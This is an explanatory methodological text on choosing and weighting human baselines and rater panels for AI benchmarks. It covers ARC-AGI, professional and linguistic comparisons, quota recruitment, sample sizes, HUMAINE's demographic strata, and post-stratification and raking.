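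Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won this year's competition on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. This is far above the average human participant's 53% or less, but below the panel's 100%.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a best score of 55.5% in the last competition on the first version, held in 2024. That was below the crowdworkers' average, but competitors had very limited computing power. Systems that can solve 90% of the second version's harder tasks should now do much better on the first version.

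### How much of the difference comes from the people

The human averages fall from 98% for the hand-picked pair to 64%, about 53% and 42%, but the tasks, pay, number of attempts and definition of success also changed. The drop therefore doesn't show that San Franciscans are worse at puzzles than online crowdworkers.

LeGris and colleagues' data help separate some of these effects. Their two groups came from the same platform and received the same pay, and the harder tasks lowered the average by 12 points. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the evaluation score by 16 points. Counting tasks that at least one person solved, rather than averaging over people, raised it by another 35. The gap between the crowdworkers and the hand-picked pair is about 33 points, but the pair worked on different tasks, so selecting talented people may account for only part of it.

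Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) collected a second ARC-AGI-3 sample for *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They recruited 64 people through Prolific and asked each to play three of the public games while thinking aloud. The published dataset contains 144 successful plays and no failures, so it gives no success rate to compare with the San Francisco sample's 42%. To isolate the effect of the participants, a researcher would have to give both pools the same tasks, with the same pay, time and scoring.

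The choice of participants probably matters a good deal, because individual scores vary so widely that a mismatch between the panel and the target population can cause a large bias. On the first version's evaluation set, 33.8% of LeGris and colleagues' participants solved every task they tried, and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2% chance of solving each of five random tasks, only 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Dropouts explain some of this difference, since anyone who left after one task had solved either all or none of the tasks they tried, but there were too few dropouts to explain all of it.

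#### Effort

Some of that variation is in motivation. The crowdworkers got $10 for about half an hour, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described their solution adequately. So they had little financial reason to persist with a hard puzzle. About a quarter of those on the evaluation set left early, compared with 11% on the easier training set. If the people who left were struggling, the 64.2% average is too high an estimate for everyone who started.

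In San Francisco, the $5 bonus gave people a reason to succeed, but the 90-minute limit also gave them a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. Half of all unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players had at least 20. The 42% therefore measures both how many people could finish a game and how many thought it worth the trouble, whereas boredom and hourly pay don't affect a model's score. ARC Prize also excluded a few people who rushed through the games, which probably raised the success rate.

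#### Practice

The participants on all three versions were mostly new to the puzzles, but the models may not have been. ARC Prize suspects that developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. It noticed that Gemini 3 correctly matched the benchmark's numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not include the benchmark's name or explain which number stood for which colour.

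Comparing a practised model with an unpractised person shows which would do the task better today, but it is weak evidence of which learns faster. A baseline for learning ability needs people and models with similarly little practice, so ARC Prize gives each person only one attempt at an environment and keeps most environments private. For a claim about routine work, the participants should have as much practice as the people who do that work.

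### Accountants under test conditions

Professional baselines usually have few participants, because professionals are expensive and their tasks are long. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study by Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts and data. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants in the United States and gave them four scenarios in which they had to close a company's books at the end of a month. They searched the company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and delivered a table.

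The accountants averaged about 37%, and individual results ranged from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

The task authors originally designed the tasks to make AI models fail, with hidden requirements that build on one another, so overlooking one number could lose much of the score. They expected junior accountants to average only 30% and mid-level ones 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, which Barton acknowledges made the tasks harder. The low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that accountants get most of their usual work wrong. Mercor sells services for training and testing AI, so it has a commercial interest in studies of this kind.

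Twelve accountants is a small panel, though larger than the nine people behind the human score on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. If the accountants' individual averages had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval around their 37% score would run from about 21% to 53%. The best models now get everything right, so they outscore the accountants anywhere in that range. When models were scoring around 40%, the uncertainty would have made it unclear whether they did.

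Mercor calls these accountants junior, but they averaged five and a half years' experience, so a reader who pictures recent graduates would underestimate them.

### Contractors and maintainers

General expertise is often less useful than knowing a particular workplace. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. The comparison covered only a few issues, so the exact range is uncertain.

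Both groups were competent, but the maintainers already knew how the code was organized and why it had been written that way, while the contractors had to find out. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes to fix a bug, a contractor needs three hours and an AI agent needs one hour. The agent is three times as fast as the contractor but takes three times as long as the maintainer. A company that would otherwise hire a contractor therefore has more to gain from the agent than one that already employs the maintainer.

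### Native speakers and self-described linguists

Researchers often assume that language tasks require native speakers with relevant training. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested this assumption in a small study using 174 Reddit comments that contained a form of the word "they". Each participant labelled 48 comments, deciding whether the pronoun referred to a group, to no one in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person.

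| Group | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers on Prolific who said they had English-language expertise | 41 | 68.5% |
| Native speakers on Prolific without that expertise | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics, nearly all non-native | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-described experts did no better than the other native speakers. Hartmann suspects that the platform's label, "English language", did not make people think of linguistics, and the paper's requirements for age and sex left too few candidates to ask for a linguistics degree as well. The local students, for whom English was a second language, did best, but there were only seven of them, and their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which gave them some experience with the subject.

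The study can't separate the effects of first language, training and attentiveness, because the students differed from the crowdworkers in all three. Hartmann also recruited only women aged 20 to 27, whom earlier research suggested would be especially good at this task, so the averages don't describe English speakers in general. Other tasks, such as those involving idioms or jokes, may depend more on first language. But the results are a good reason to give candidates a short qualifying test instead of trusting their profiles.

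The method of combining results made a large difference here too. The 48 students and self-described experts averaged about 70%, but their majority vote was correct 86.2% of the time because individual mistakes often cancelled out. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, while one student scored 95.7%.

That student's score is likely to include some luck, since it was the highest of 73. It corresponds to 44 correct answers out of 46, and someone whose true accuracy was 88% would do at least that well about 7% of the time. But the comments she was scored on seem to have been harder than average, as the best model reached only 89.9% on them. She may well be better than the models, and testing her on a second set of comments would help to show whether she is.

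Hartmann also calculated an average of 78.5% for high performers, after removing people who did badly on comments that required extra context and keeping the more accurate half of the rest. This average has a similar problem, because it includes the answers used to select the group. A fairer method is to select people on one set of tasks and score them on another.

### Choosing the reference

The right people for a performance baseline are those whose work or ability the claim is about:

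| Claim about the model | Whom to test | Which result to report |
|---|---|---|
| It does better than most people | A random sample of adults | The median over everyone, including those who fail |
| It does better than its users would alone | Typical users, with their usual tools | The average or median user |
| It can do a professional's work | Practitioners with normal experience, tools and knowledge of the workplace | The median practitioner, or a recognised pass mark |
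| It does better than any human | The best people available, with enough time and pay to do their best | The top person's score on new tasks |

The choice between the average and the median matters when results are uneven. If six of ten people score 0% and four score 100%, the average is 40% and the median is 0%. A report on such a group should give the whole distribution.

The median practitioner may be too low a bar for a claim about professionals. If half of a profession would make a dangerous mistake, a model could beat the median and still be unsafe, so a pass mark based on acceptable errors is better. For a claim about the best human, researchers should state how many people they tested, since the top score tends to rise with the size of the panel. A team's joint result, such as a majority vote or a list of tasks that at least one member solved, belongs in a separate comparison because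 it is not any one person's score. That comparison is useful for deciding whether a model could replace a group of people.

These choices also determine when a model "passed humans". In Mercor's study, OpenAI's o3 overtook the average accountant in spring 2025. The task writers expected a mid-level accountant to score 55%, and no model passed that until about August, when GPT-5 came out and scored about 69%. Models took longer to pass the best accountant's score of about 90%, but had done so by October 2026. The choice of accountant therefore moves the date by at least several months, and probably more.

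On ARC-AGI-2, models reached the average participant's score around the end of 2025. A year later, Chen's system has still not matched the 100% attributed to the panel. On the pronoun task, Kimi K3 has outscored the majority vote but not the best student.

The choice of human baseline matters less when models improve very quickly. In July 2026, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.78%, well below what an average visitor would probably have scored. By September, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter was more efficient than the median finisher on almost every level, so models had passed both baselines within about two months.

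## Recruiting by group

Once researchers know whose answers they need, they can recruit that mix of people instead of taking whoever signs up first. In stratified recruitment, they divide the target population into groups, called strata, and set a quota for the number of people from each. When a stratum's quota is full, they stop accepting people from it.

For a volunteer panel, the main benefit of quotas is less bias, because they can give each group the same share of the sample as it has of the target population. They improve precision much less. *Stratified Sampling*, a set of university course notes, gives an example in which 40% of one half of a population and 60% of the other half choose an option. Stratifying a random sample of that population improves precision about as much as adding 4% more people.

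Filling quotas with volunteers doesn't produce a random sample, because people within each group still decide for themselves whether to take part. The UK's Government Analysis Function (2018) expects a well-designed quota sample to represent a population better than a self-selected one, but it still classes quota sampling as a non-probability method.

### Choosing attributes and filling the places

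A quota makes sense for an attribute that plausibly affects the judgment and whose distribution in the target population is known. Age meets both conditions for ChatGPT's users. Patience may well affect ratings too, but no survey measures how many users are patient. Some published shares are rather old. For example, Prolific bases the political shares in its ready-made representative samples on 2023 and 2024 data from Statista and YouGov.

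Researchers then have to decide whether to set quotas for single attributes or for combinations. Suppose half of a product's users are under 35, half are graduates, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. A panel split equally between young graduates and older non-graduates fills every single-attribute quota. If young graduates prefer model A 70% of the time and everyone else does 50% of the time, the overall preference for A is 55% among users but 60% in the panel. The error arises only because the effect of age depends on whether someone has a degree. If youth and a degree each added a fixed amount to the preference for A, the panel would give the right answer.

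Matching a sample on several characteristics at once quickly reduces the number of people a pool can supply. At the time of writing, Prolific can supply up to 8,000 people for a US sample matched on politics, but only 1,200 for one matched on politics and ethnicity. Its ready-made samples represent all adults in the UK or the US, and researchers can't add filters such as education or occupation. A company that wants a sample to represent its users therefore has to set its own quotas.

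Recruitment should start with the scarcest groups. If a study needs 100 older nurses and finds only 60, the researcher can still shrink the panel or recruit elsewhere, which is much harder after most of the budget has gone to people who were easy to find. But if the older raters finish in March and the younger ones in April, the effect of a model update in between could be mistaken for an age difference, so all raters should judge the same version of the model.

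*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), a comparison of human and AI tutors, balanced its rater panel after the first round of hiring. The researchers first hired 21 people with teaching experience, then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over. The final panel had 14 men out of 35. Without the seven added men, it would have had seven out of 28. No quota covered ethnicity, and 20 of the 35 raters were Black.

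Prolific fills representative samples mostly first come, first served. If places remain after 48 hours, the researcher can remove the age limits on them, so that a place for an Asian woman aged 28 to 37 becomes open to Asian women of any age. Prolific then reports an accuracy figure, the percentage of all the requirements that participants met. In its example, the accuracy is 96% although 100 of the 1,000 participants missed at least one requirement. If all 100 were younger people in places meant for older ones, the panel would be 10 percentage points short of older people. The HUMAINE results below suggest that age is a bad limit to remove when people are comparing chatbots.

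### Checking that people belong to their group

When a study has places left for a group that is hard to recruit, people have a reason to lie about belonging to it. In February 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an online opt-in survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no Americans do, but 12% of respondents under 30 and 24% of those who identified as Hispanic said yes. If people who click at random say yes half the time, nearly half of the respondents who identified as Hispanic were clicking at random. Pew suggests that people who give false answers may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers particularly want to recruit those groups.

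Raters who falsely claim to belong to a group hide real differences between groups. Suppose older people prefer option A 40% of the time and younger people prefer it 60% of the time. If 30% of the raters recruited as older are actually younger, the older group's measured preference for A rises to 46%, even though the quota is full.

Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that as many as 80% of people who completed a paid study on Mechanical Turk misrepresented themselves to qualify. Misrepresentation was not substantial when there was no money to gain. Chandler and Paolacci (2017) point out in *Lie for a Dime* that people can also work out the qualifying answer after an earlier rejection. It is therefore safer to select people by profile answers they gave before the study existed, and then ask the same questions again.

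Stricter checks can increase error. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that matching respondents to voter records had this effect because it removed genuine people. A check that recent movers or immigrants often fail could bring back the mismatch that the quotas had removed.

### Dividing the places between groups

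Suppose a company can afford 1,000 raters and wants them to represent ChatGPT's US users, with the age mix estimated earlier. Proportional allocation matches each group's share of the panel to its share of the users, while equal allocation gives every group the same number of places. The margins of error in the table are for 95% intervals around a preference near 50%, and the overall margin for the equal panel assumes that the company weights each group by its share of the users when it calculates the average.

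| Age | Share of users | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 28.1% | 281 | 250 |
| 30–49 | 42.3% | 423 | 250 |
| 50–64 | 19.7% | 197 | 250 |
| 65 and over | 9.9% | 99 | 250 |
| Margin of error, all users | | ± 3.1 points | ± 3.4 points |
| Margin of error, 65 and over | | ± 9.8 points | ± 6.2 points |

Proportional allocation is the natural choice when a study needs a single overall figure. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) used it in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, which compares people's social biases with those of language models. They recruited about 500 people for each of four tasks and matched the age and gender mix of Germany or the United States.

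Equal allocation is better for comparing groups. In this example, it reduces overall precision only slightly and makes the result for the oldest users much more useful.

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall figure for a fixed number of people. It takes its name from Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934, although Alexander Chuprov had found it in 1923. It gives more places to groups whose members differ more from one another:

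places for a group = total places × (group's share × its standard deviation) ÷ Σ (share × standard deviation)

Adjusting each group's sample size for its standard deviation is hardly worth doing when raters choose between two models. The standard deviation is 0.50 when a group splits evenly and still 0.46 when it splits 70 to 30, so the resulting sample sizes are close to those from proportional allocation.

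Test scores can vary much more in one group than in another. Suppose half of a target population is experienced staff, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half is new staff, with a standard deviation of 30. Neyman allocation gives 50 of 200 places to the experienced staff and 150 to the new staff. The average is then as precise as one from a proportional panel of 250 people. But if the researcher mistakenly swaps the two standard deviations, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 for proportional allocation. So the method is suitable only when earlier data show how much each group varies.

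The formula can also include costs. Statistics Poland's *Neyman allocation* gives the rule that a group's places should be inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per person. If surgeons cost four times as much as other raters, they get half the places they otherwise would.

Researchers can also adjust how many ratings they collect from each group as results come in. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested this on the POPQUORN politeness ratings, using software that collected more ratings from groups whose answers a language model predicted badly. People aged 50 and over supplied 12.2 ratings on average instead of 9.2, and the error in their group's result fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points, presumably because the other groups had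 fewer ratings.

### How many people each group needs

To place one group's preference within 5 percentage points, a researcher needs about 385 people from that group:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance when the group is evenly split, which is the worst case. The size of the target population hardly matters unless the population is very small.

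Comparing two groups takes more people, because both results contain chance error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the researcher needs about 390 people in each group:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10² = 392

The 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 people per group and a 20-point difference takes 98. The company in the example could reliably detect a difference of about 12.5 points with 250 people in each age group, but with the proportional panel, the difference between the youngest and oldest users would have to be more than about 16 points.

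These figures assume one answer per person. If each person judges ten pairs of answers and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.2, as in the earlier examples, those ten judgments carry as much information as 3.6 independent ones. A group then needs about 108 people and 1,080 judgments to reach the same 5-point margin.

### HUMAINE's 22 groups

For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants through Prolific to compare 28 models. They set up 22 strata, 10 in the United States and 12 in the United Kingdom. The US strata were three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups. The UK strata were three age groups, four ethnic groups and supporters of five parties. The strata had roughly equal numbers of comparisons, from 1,848 to 2,636 each.

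Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they said which model was better overall and on four narrower questions, or declared a tie. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, the Mistral model mentioned earlier, ranked 1st with the youngest group in the United States and 5th with the oldest. In the UK, it fell from 2nd to 10th. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people. Both models are old by now, but newer ones could easily show similar shifts, since people of different ages may still want different things from a chatbot.

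#### How much of the movement is chance

Some of the difference in rankings between groups must be sampling noise. Each comparison involves two of the 28 models, so a typical model appeared in only 132 to 188 comparisons per group. That leaves a margin of error of 7 to 9 points around its win rate in each group. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, and near-ties produce large shifts in rank. If ten models were equally good, their positions in two separate panels would differ by an average of 3.3 places by chance.

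Chance does not so easily explain why age had about twice the effect of ethnicity, because the strata were of similar size and chance should have moved the ranks by similar amounts for each attribute. This suggests chance accounts for perhaps 1.3 of the 2.8 places, though the estimate is rough because HUMAINE's statistical model pulls weak group effects towards zero. Magistral Medium's fall also appeared in both countries, but its size is probably not typical because Petrova and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

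#### What the comparison leaves out

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so benefits if developers believe that a panel's make-up matters. They published their data, so others can check the results. They did not stratify by gender or education, so HUMAINE shows only that age mattered more than politics and ethnicity. Education might matter more than any of these.

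The age groups may also have asked about different things. This hardly matters for a general chatbot, because its users choose their own topics too. But 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical help, so the makers of a coding assistant shouldn't assume that their users differ by age in the same way.

The choice of question affects how many people a study needs. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for the overall winner but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. To get 385 comparisons with a winner, a researcher would have to collect about 430 comparisons for the overall question and 1,100 for the trust, ethics and safety question.

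#### Single attributes or 96 combinations

Each of HUMAINE's 22 strata is defined by a single attribute, so the strata overlap. A Hispanic Democrat aged 25 could take part three times, once in each group. Recruiting separately for every combination of age, ethnicity and politics would require 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cells in the United States and 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 in the United Kingdom, or 96 in all. With 385 people in each cell, the study would need 36,960 participants, more than one and a half times as many as it had.

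Petrova and colleagues had too little data for this. Half of the three-way combinations had 105 observations or fewer, and even one two-way combination, Black participants who supported Reform UK, had only 26.

HUMAINE checked whether pairs of attributes affected how often people declared a tie, beyond what the separate attributes predicted. In the United States, no pair differed from the prediction by more than 2.0 percentage points, and chance alone typically moves the tie rate by 2.4 points in the smallest cells, which had about 170 observations each. The largest difference in the UK was 8.5 points, but it came from a cell of 26 people, where chance typically causes a difference of about 6 points. These results give little reason to pay to recruit for all 96 cells, although this check covered only ties, and combinations of attributes could still affect which model people prefer.

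### More raters per item or more items

In a judgment baseline, a researcher also has to decide how many people judge each item. A budget of 1,000 ratings would let five people judge each of 200 items, or 50 people judge each of 20.

In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty of Google Research argue that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend adding items to test whether a model matches the majority vote, and adding raters, often to more than ten per item, to capture the range of opinion. Their advice draws on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026). For every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues found that as many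 as 100 raters per item could be the best use of a fixed budget.

These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked which rater gave each rating. They simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered, then calculated how many ratings were needed to tell them apart. In a dataset where the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, tracking raters raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. For the DICES safety ratings, it raised the best number of raters per item on one measure from 40 to 100.

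This advice is for researchers who compare a model with people item by item. An average over the whole benchmark has three sources of chance error:

variance = item variance ÷ items + rater variance ÷ people + remaining variance ÷ ratings

Suppose these variances are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The table shows four ways to spend 1,000 ratings.

| Items | Raters per item | Different people | Items per person | Standard error |
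|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 7.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 200 | 5 | 2.5 points |

The second and fourth plans have the same number of raters per item, but the fourth is more than twice as precise because it spreads the work over ten times as many people. The first plan has plenty of raters but too few items to represent a benchmark.

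Reporting each group's view of each item takes far more ratings. Twenty raters from each of four age groups make 80 per item, so 1,000 ratings would cover only 12 items. Most researchers will do better to compare the groups' averages over many shared items and use large panels only for a few items where a disagreement would change a decision.

### Groups that quotas cannot fill or repair

Some groups have too few members on a platform to fill a quota. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether people change their minds when a chatbot corrects a false statement. The researchers recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers through Prolific and tried to balance education across the three groups, but there were too few Chinese speakers. The Chinese speakers who took part were more educated than the other two groups.

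Explicit corrections reliably changed the beliefs of English and German speakers but not those of Chinese speakers. The groups differed in education as well as language, so either could explain the difference. So could chance, because splitting 300 people among three languages and four types of reply leaves only about 25 people for each combination.

A researcher who can't fill a group's quota can recruit outside the platform, for example through community organisations or a product's own customer list. Merging the group with a similar one is easier, but it assumes that the two groups judge alike. If neither is possible, the researcher should report that the group is missing and make no claim about it.

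The people who fill a quota can also be unusual for their group. A quota for 20-year-old students, for example, could fill up with students who rate chatbots every week. *Pushback in a Haystack* warns that many Prolific members are experienced at evaluating AI and are paid to pay attention, so they may not behave like students preparing for an exam.

We can sometimes guess which way this shifts the result. Even after reading an explicit correction, the English and German speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate less than half the time. Students who skim the answer would probably notice the correction less often, although students who know the subject well might do better.

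A more reliable approach is to ask participants how often they evaluate AI and test whether this experience affects their answers. A company can also invite some of its own users and compare their answers with those of platform members of the same age and education.

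## Weighting the results to match the target

If a panel's mix is still wrong after recruitment, researchers can correct it in the calculation by counting some people's answers more than others'. The simplest method is post-stratification, in which everyone in a stratum gets the same weight:

weight = stratum's share of target ÷ stratum's share of sample

The earlier panel had 70% younger raters and 30% older raters, while the users were 40% younger and 60% older. Each younger rater therefore gets a weight of 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 0.57, and each older rater gets 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2.0. In a panel of 1,000, the 700 younger raters then count as 400 people and the 300 older raters as 600. Since younger raters prefer model A 60% of the time and older raters 40%, the overall preference for model A falls from 54% to 48%, the correct figure for these users. The company can make this correction without recruiting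 new raters if it knows the ages of its current raters and the age mix of its users.

### What weighting costs in precision

The weighted result depends heavily on the 300 older raters, so chance differences among them now matter more. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much precision this costs:

1. The weighted average is Σ(w × y) ÷ Σw, where y is a rater's answer and w is their weight.
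2. If the answers are independent and all have the same variance σ², the variance of that average is σ² × Σw² ÷ (Σw)².
3. A plain average over n people has a variance of σ² ÷ n.
4. The two variances are equal when n = (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is the effective sample size.

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and the squared weights add up to 700 × 0.571² + 300 × 2² = 1,429. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² ÷ 1,429 = 700, so the company loses the equivalent of 300 raters by weighting.

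Weighting is worthwhile here because it removes 6 points of bias and raises the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.9 points. With a panel of 20, however, it would slightly raise the typical total error, from 12.7 to 13.1 points, because the result would depend mostly on six older people. Weighting starts to reduce the total error at about 26 raters.

If each rater judges several pairs, both losses apply. With ten pairs per rater, as in the previous section's example, 1,000 judgments are worth about 357 independent ones, and weighting reduces that to about 250.

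Kish's formula is an approximation. Little and Vartivarian say in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that it works well when the weighting attribute is only weakly related to the answers. They also point out that it doesn't measure the reduction in bias, which is the reason for weighting. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* warns that the formula can misstate the effect of weighting.

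Kish's formula can be far off for performance baselines. Suppose new staff average 40 points on a test and experienced staff average 80, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. With the same shares as before, the formula still gives an effective sample size of 700. But the weighted average is as precise as one from a random sample of about 11,000 people, because weighting fixes the mix of new and experienced staff, which would vary by chance in a random sample.

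### Raking

Post-stratification on age and education together requires knowing what share of the target users falls into each combination, such as older graduates. Researchers often know only the separate totals, for instance that 60% of users are older and 40% are graduates. They can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one attribute at a time and repeats the cycle until all the totals fit.

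| Group | Raters | After matching age | After matching education | Final | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 400 | 229 | 145 | 137 | 0.34 |
| Younger non-graduates | 300 | 171 | 277 | 263 | 0.88 |
| Older graduates | 200 | 400 | 255 | 263 | 1.32 |
| Older non-graduates | 100 | 200 | 323 | 337 | 3.37 |

The first step corrects the age shares but leaves graduates at 63%. The second corrects education but raises the younger share to 42%. After another round, both age and education match the target almost exactly. The effective sample size is now about 570, because the 100 older non-graduates have to represent a third of the users.

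Raking can match every total and still get the combinations wrong. The panel in the previous section that consisted only of young graduates and older non-graduates already had the right totals for age and education. Raking would give everyone a weight of 1 and leave the 5-point error in place. If a researcher knows the shares for pairs of attributes, it is better to match those too, as Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) did in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*

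The method also needs categories, so researchers must first sort continuous attributes such as age into bands, as *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) notes. As with the mismatch measure, wide bands can hide differences.

### Trimming extreme weights

A few people with very large weights can strongly affect a result. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the target but only five of 1,000 raters. Each of the five gets a weight of 10, and the effective sample size falls to about 710. If one of them changes their answer, the overall result moves by one percentage point.

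Researchers therefore often trim weights, capping them at a chosen maximum. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) recommends trimming as one possible remedy for the very high or low weights that raking can produce.

Trimming brings back some of the bias. If the company in the first example capped its weights at 1.5, the effective sample size would rise from 700 to 800, but the result would move from 48% to 49.4%. That would make the estimate worse, because the gain in precision is much smaller than the 1.4-point shift. Trimming makes more sense for a few people with weights of 10 than for 300 people with weights of 2.

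### HUMAINE's statistical model

Another option is multilevel regression with post-stratification, which estimates each group's preference with a multilevel model and then averages the estimates, weighting each by the group's share of the target population. HUMAINE, the study that recruited chatbot raters by age, ethnicity and politics, used a version of this method.

Petrova and colleagues gave every chatbot a baseline skill and an adjustment for each demographic group. When a rater compares chatbots A and B, A's advantage is:

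η = (A's skill − B's skill) + 0.58 × (A's adjustments − B's adjustments)

Each chatbot's adjustments are the sum of those for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. The factor 0.58 is 1 ÷ √3, which keeps the combined effect of three attributes on the same scale as that of one. The advantage then determines the chances of a win, a tie and a loss:

- A wins: e^η ÷ Z
- tie: ν ÷ Z
- B wins: e^−η ÷ Z

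Z is e^η + e^−η + ν, which makes the three chances add up to 1. ν measures how readily people declare ties; at ν = 0.22, two equally good chatbots tie 10% of the time.

Suppose A's skill is 0.01 higher than B's. Raters aged 18 to 34 add 0.2 to A and subtract 0.1 from B, raters aged 55 and over do the reverse, and raters aged 35 to 54 add nothing to either. For a rater in the youngest group, η is 0.01 + 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.18, so A wins 53% of the time and B wins 37%. For a rater in the oldest group, A wins 38% of the time and B wins 52%.

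#### How small groups borrow from the rest

A group with few raters can look unusual by chance, so the model pulls its result towards the overall average. Arletti and colleagues give a formula for a simple case:

estimate = (group's result + δ × overall result) ÷ (1 + δ)

δ = variance within the group ÷ (group's size × variance between groups)

Suppose 70% of a group prefer A, compared with 50% overall. The variance within the group is 0.24, and groups typically differ from the average by 10 points, a variance of 0.01. With 24 raters in the group, δ is 1 and the estimate is 60%, halfway between the two figures. With 600 raters, δ is 0.04 and the estimate is 69%.

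This makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it can hide a real difference. If the 24 raters belong to a group that truly prefers A 70% of the time, the estimate will usually be too low.

HUMAINE's model estimates from the data how much to shrink each attribute's adjustments. For example, it shrinks all the age adjustments more when age groups mostly agree than when they clearly disagree. The model initially assumes that differences are small, so a large adjustment requires a fair amount of evidence.

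#### Averaging by population shares

Finally, Petrova and colleagues weighted each chatbot's adjustments by the groups' census shares, averaged them and added the result to the chatbot's skill. They did this separately for age, ethnicity and politics, so, as with raking, they needed only the totals for each attribute. But the model just adds the effects together, so it would mostly miss a preference that young Democrats had but that neither young people nor Democrats shared in general.

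They used the adjusted skills to calculate how many points each chatbot would score against the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. They repeated this for many sets of skills and adjustments that fitted the data, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of them. That figure accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that Prolific's members differ from other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

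### Adults or users

Census weights make a panel resemble all adults, but many adults don't use chatbots, and weighting to match chatbot users instead can change which model wins. In the invented example above, B would be about half a point ahead with the age mix of US adults. With the estimated age mix of ChatGPT's US users, who are younger, A would win 46.7% of comparisons and B 43.3%. Each result is correct for its population. HUMAINE's published ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to what adults would prefer, but a company would have to redo the last step with its own users' shares.

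A survey of 1,999 AI users on Prolific shows how much the choice of target can matter with real data. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, built a target of AI users by multiplying the number of US adults in each combination of age and education by an estimated rate of AI use, much like the earlier calculation for ChatGPT. Pew publishes those rates only by age and by education separately, so Zou used raking to estimate the rate for each combination. The table compares several sets of weights.

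| Weights | Effective sample size | ChatGPT is main assistant | Gemini is main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,999 | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| AI users: age and education | about 1,800 | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| AI users: also industry | about 1,320 | 58.0% | 25.2% |
| AI users: also estimated income and employment | about 890 | 55.5% | 27.3% |
| All US adults | about 620 | 52.0% | 30.5% |

Weighting the sample to match all US adults reduced its precision by more than two-thirds. Only 72 participants (3.6%) were 65 or over, compared with 23% of US adults, so each of them would need a weight of more than 6 to correct for age alone. The weighting also shifted the results towards Gemini, whose main users are on average four years older than ChatGPT's.

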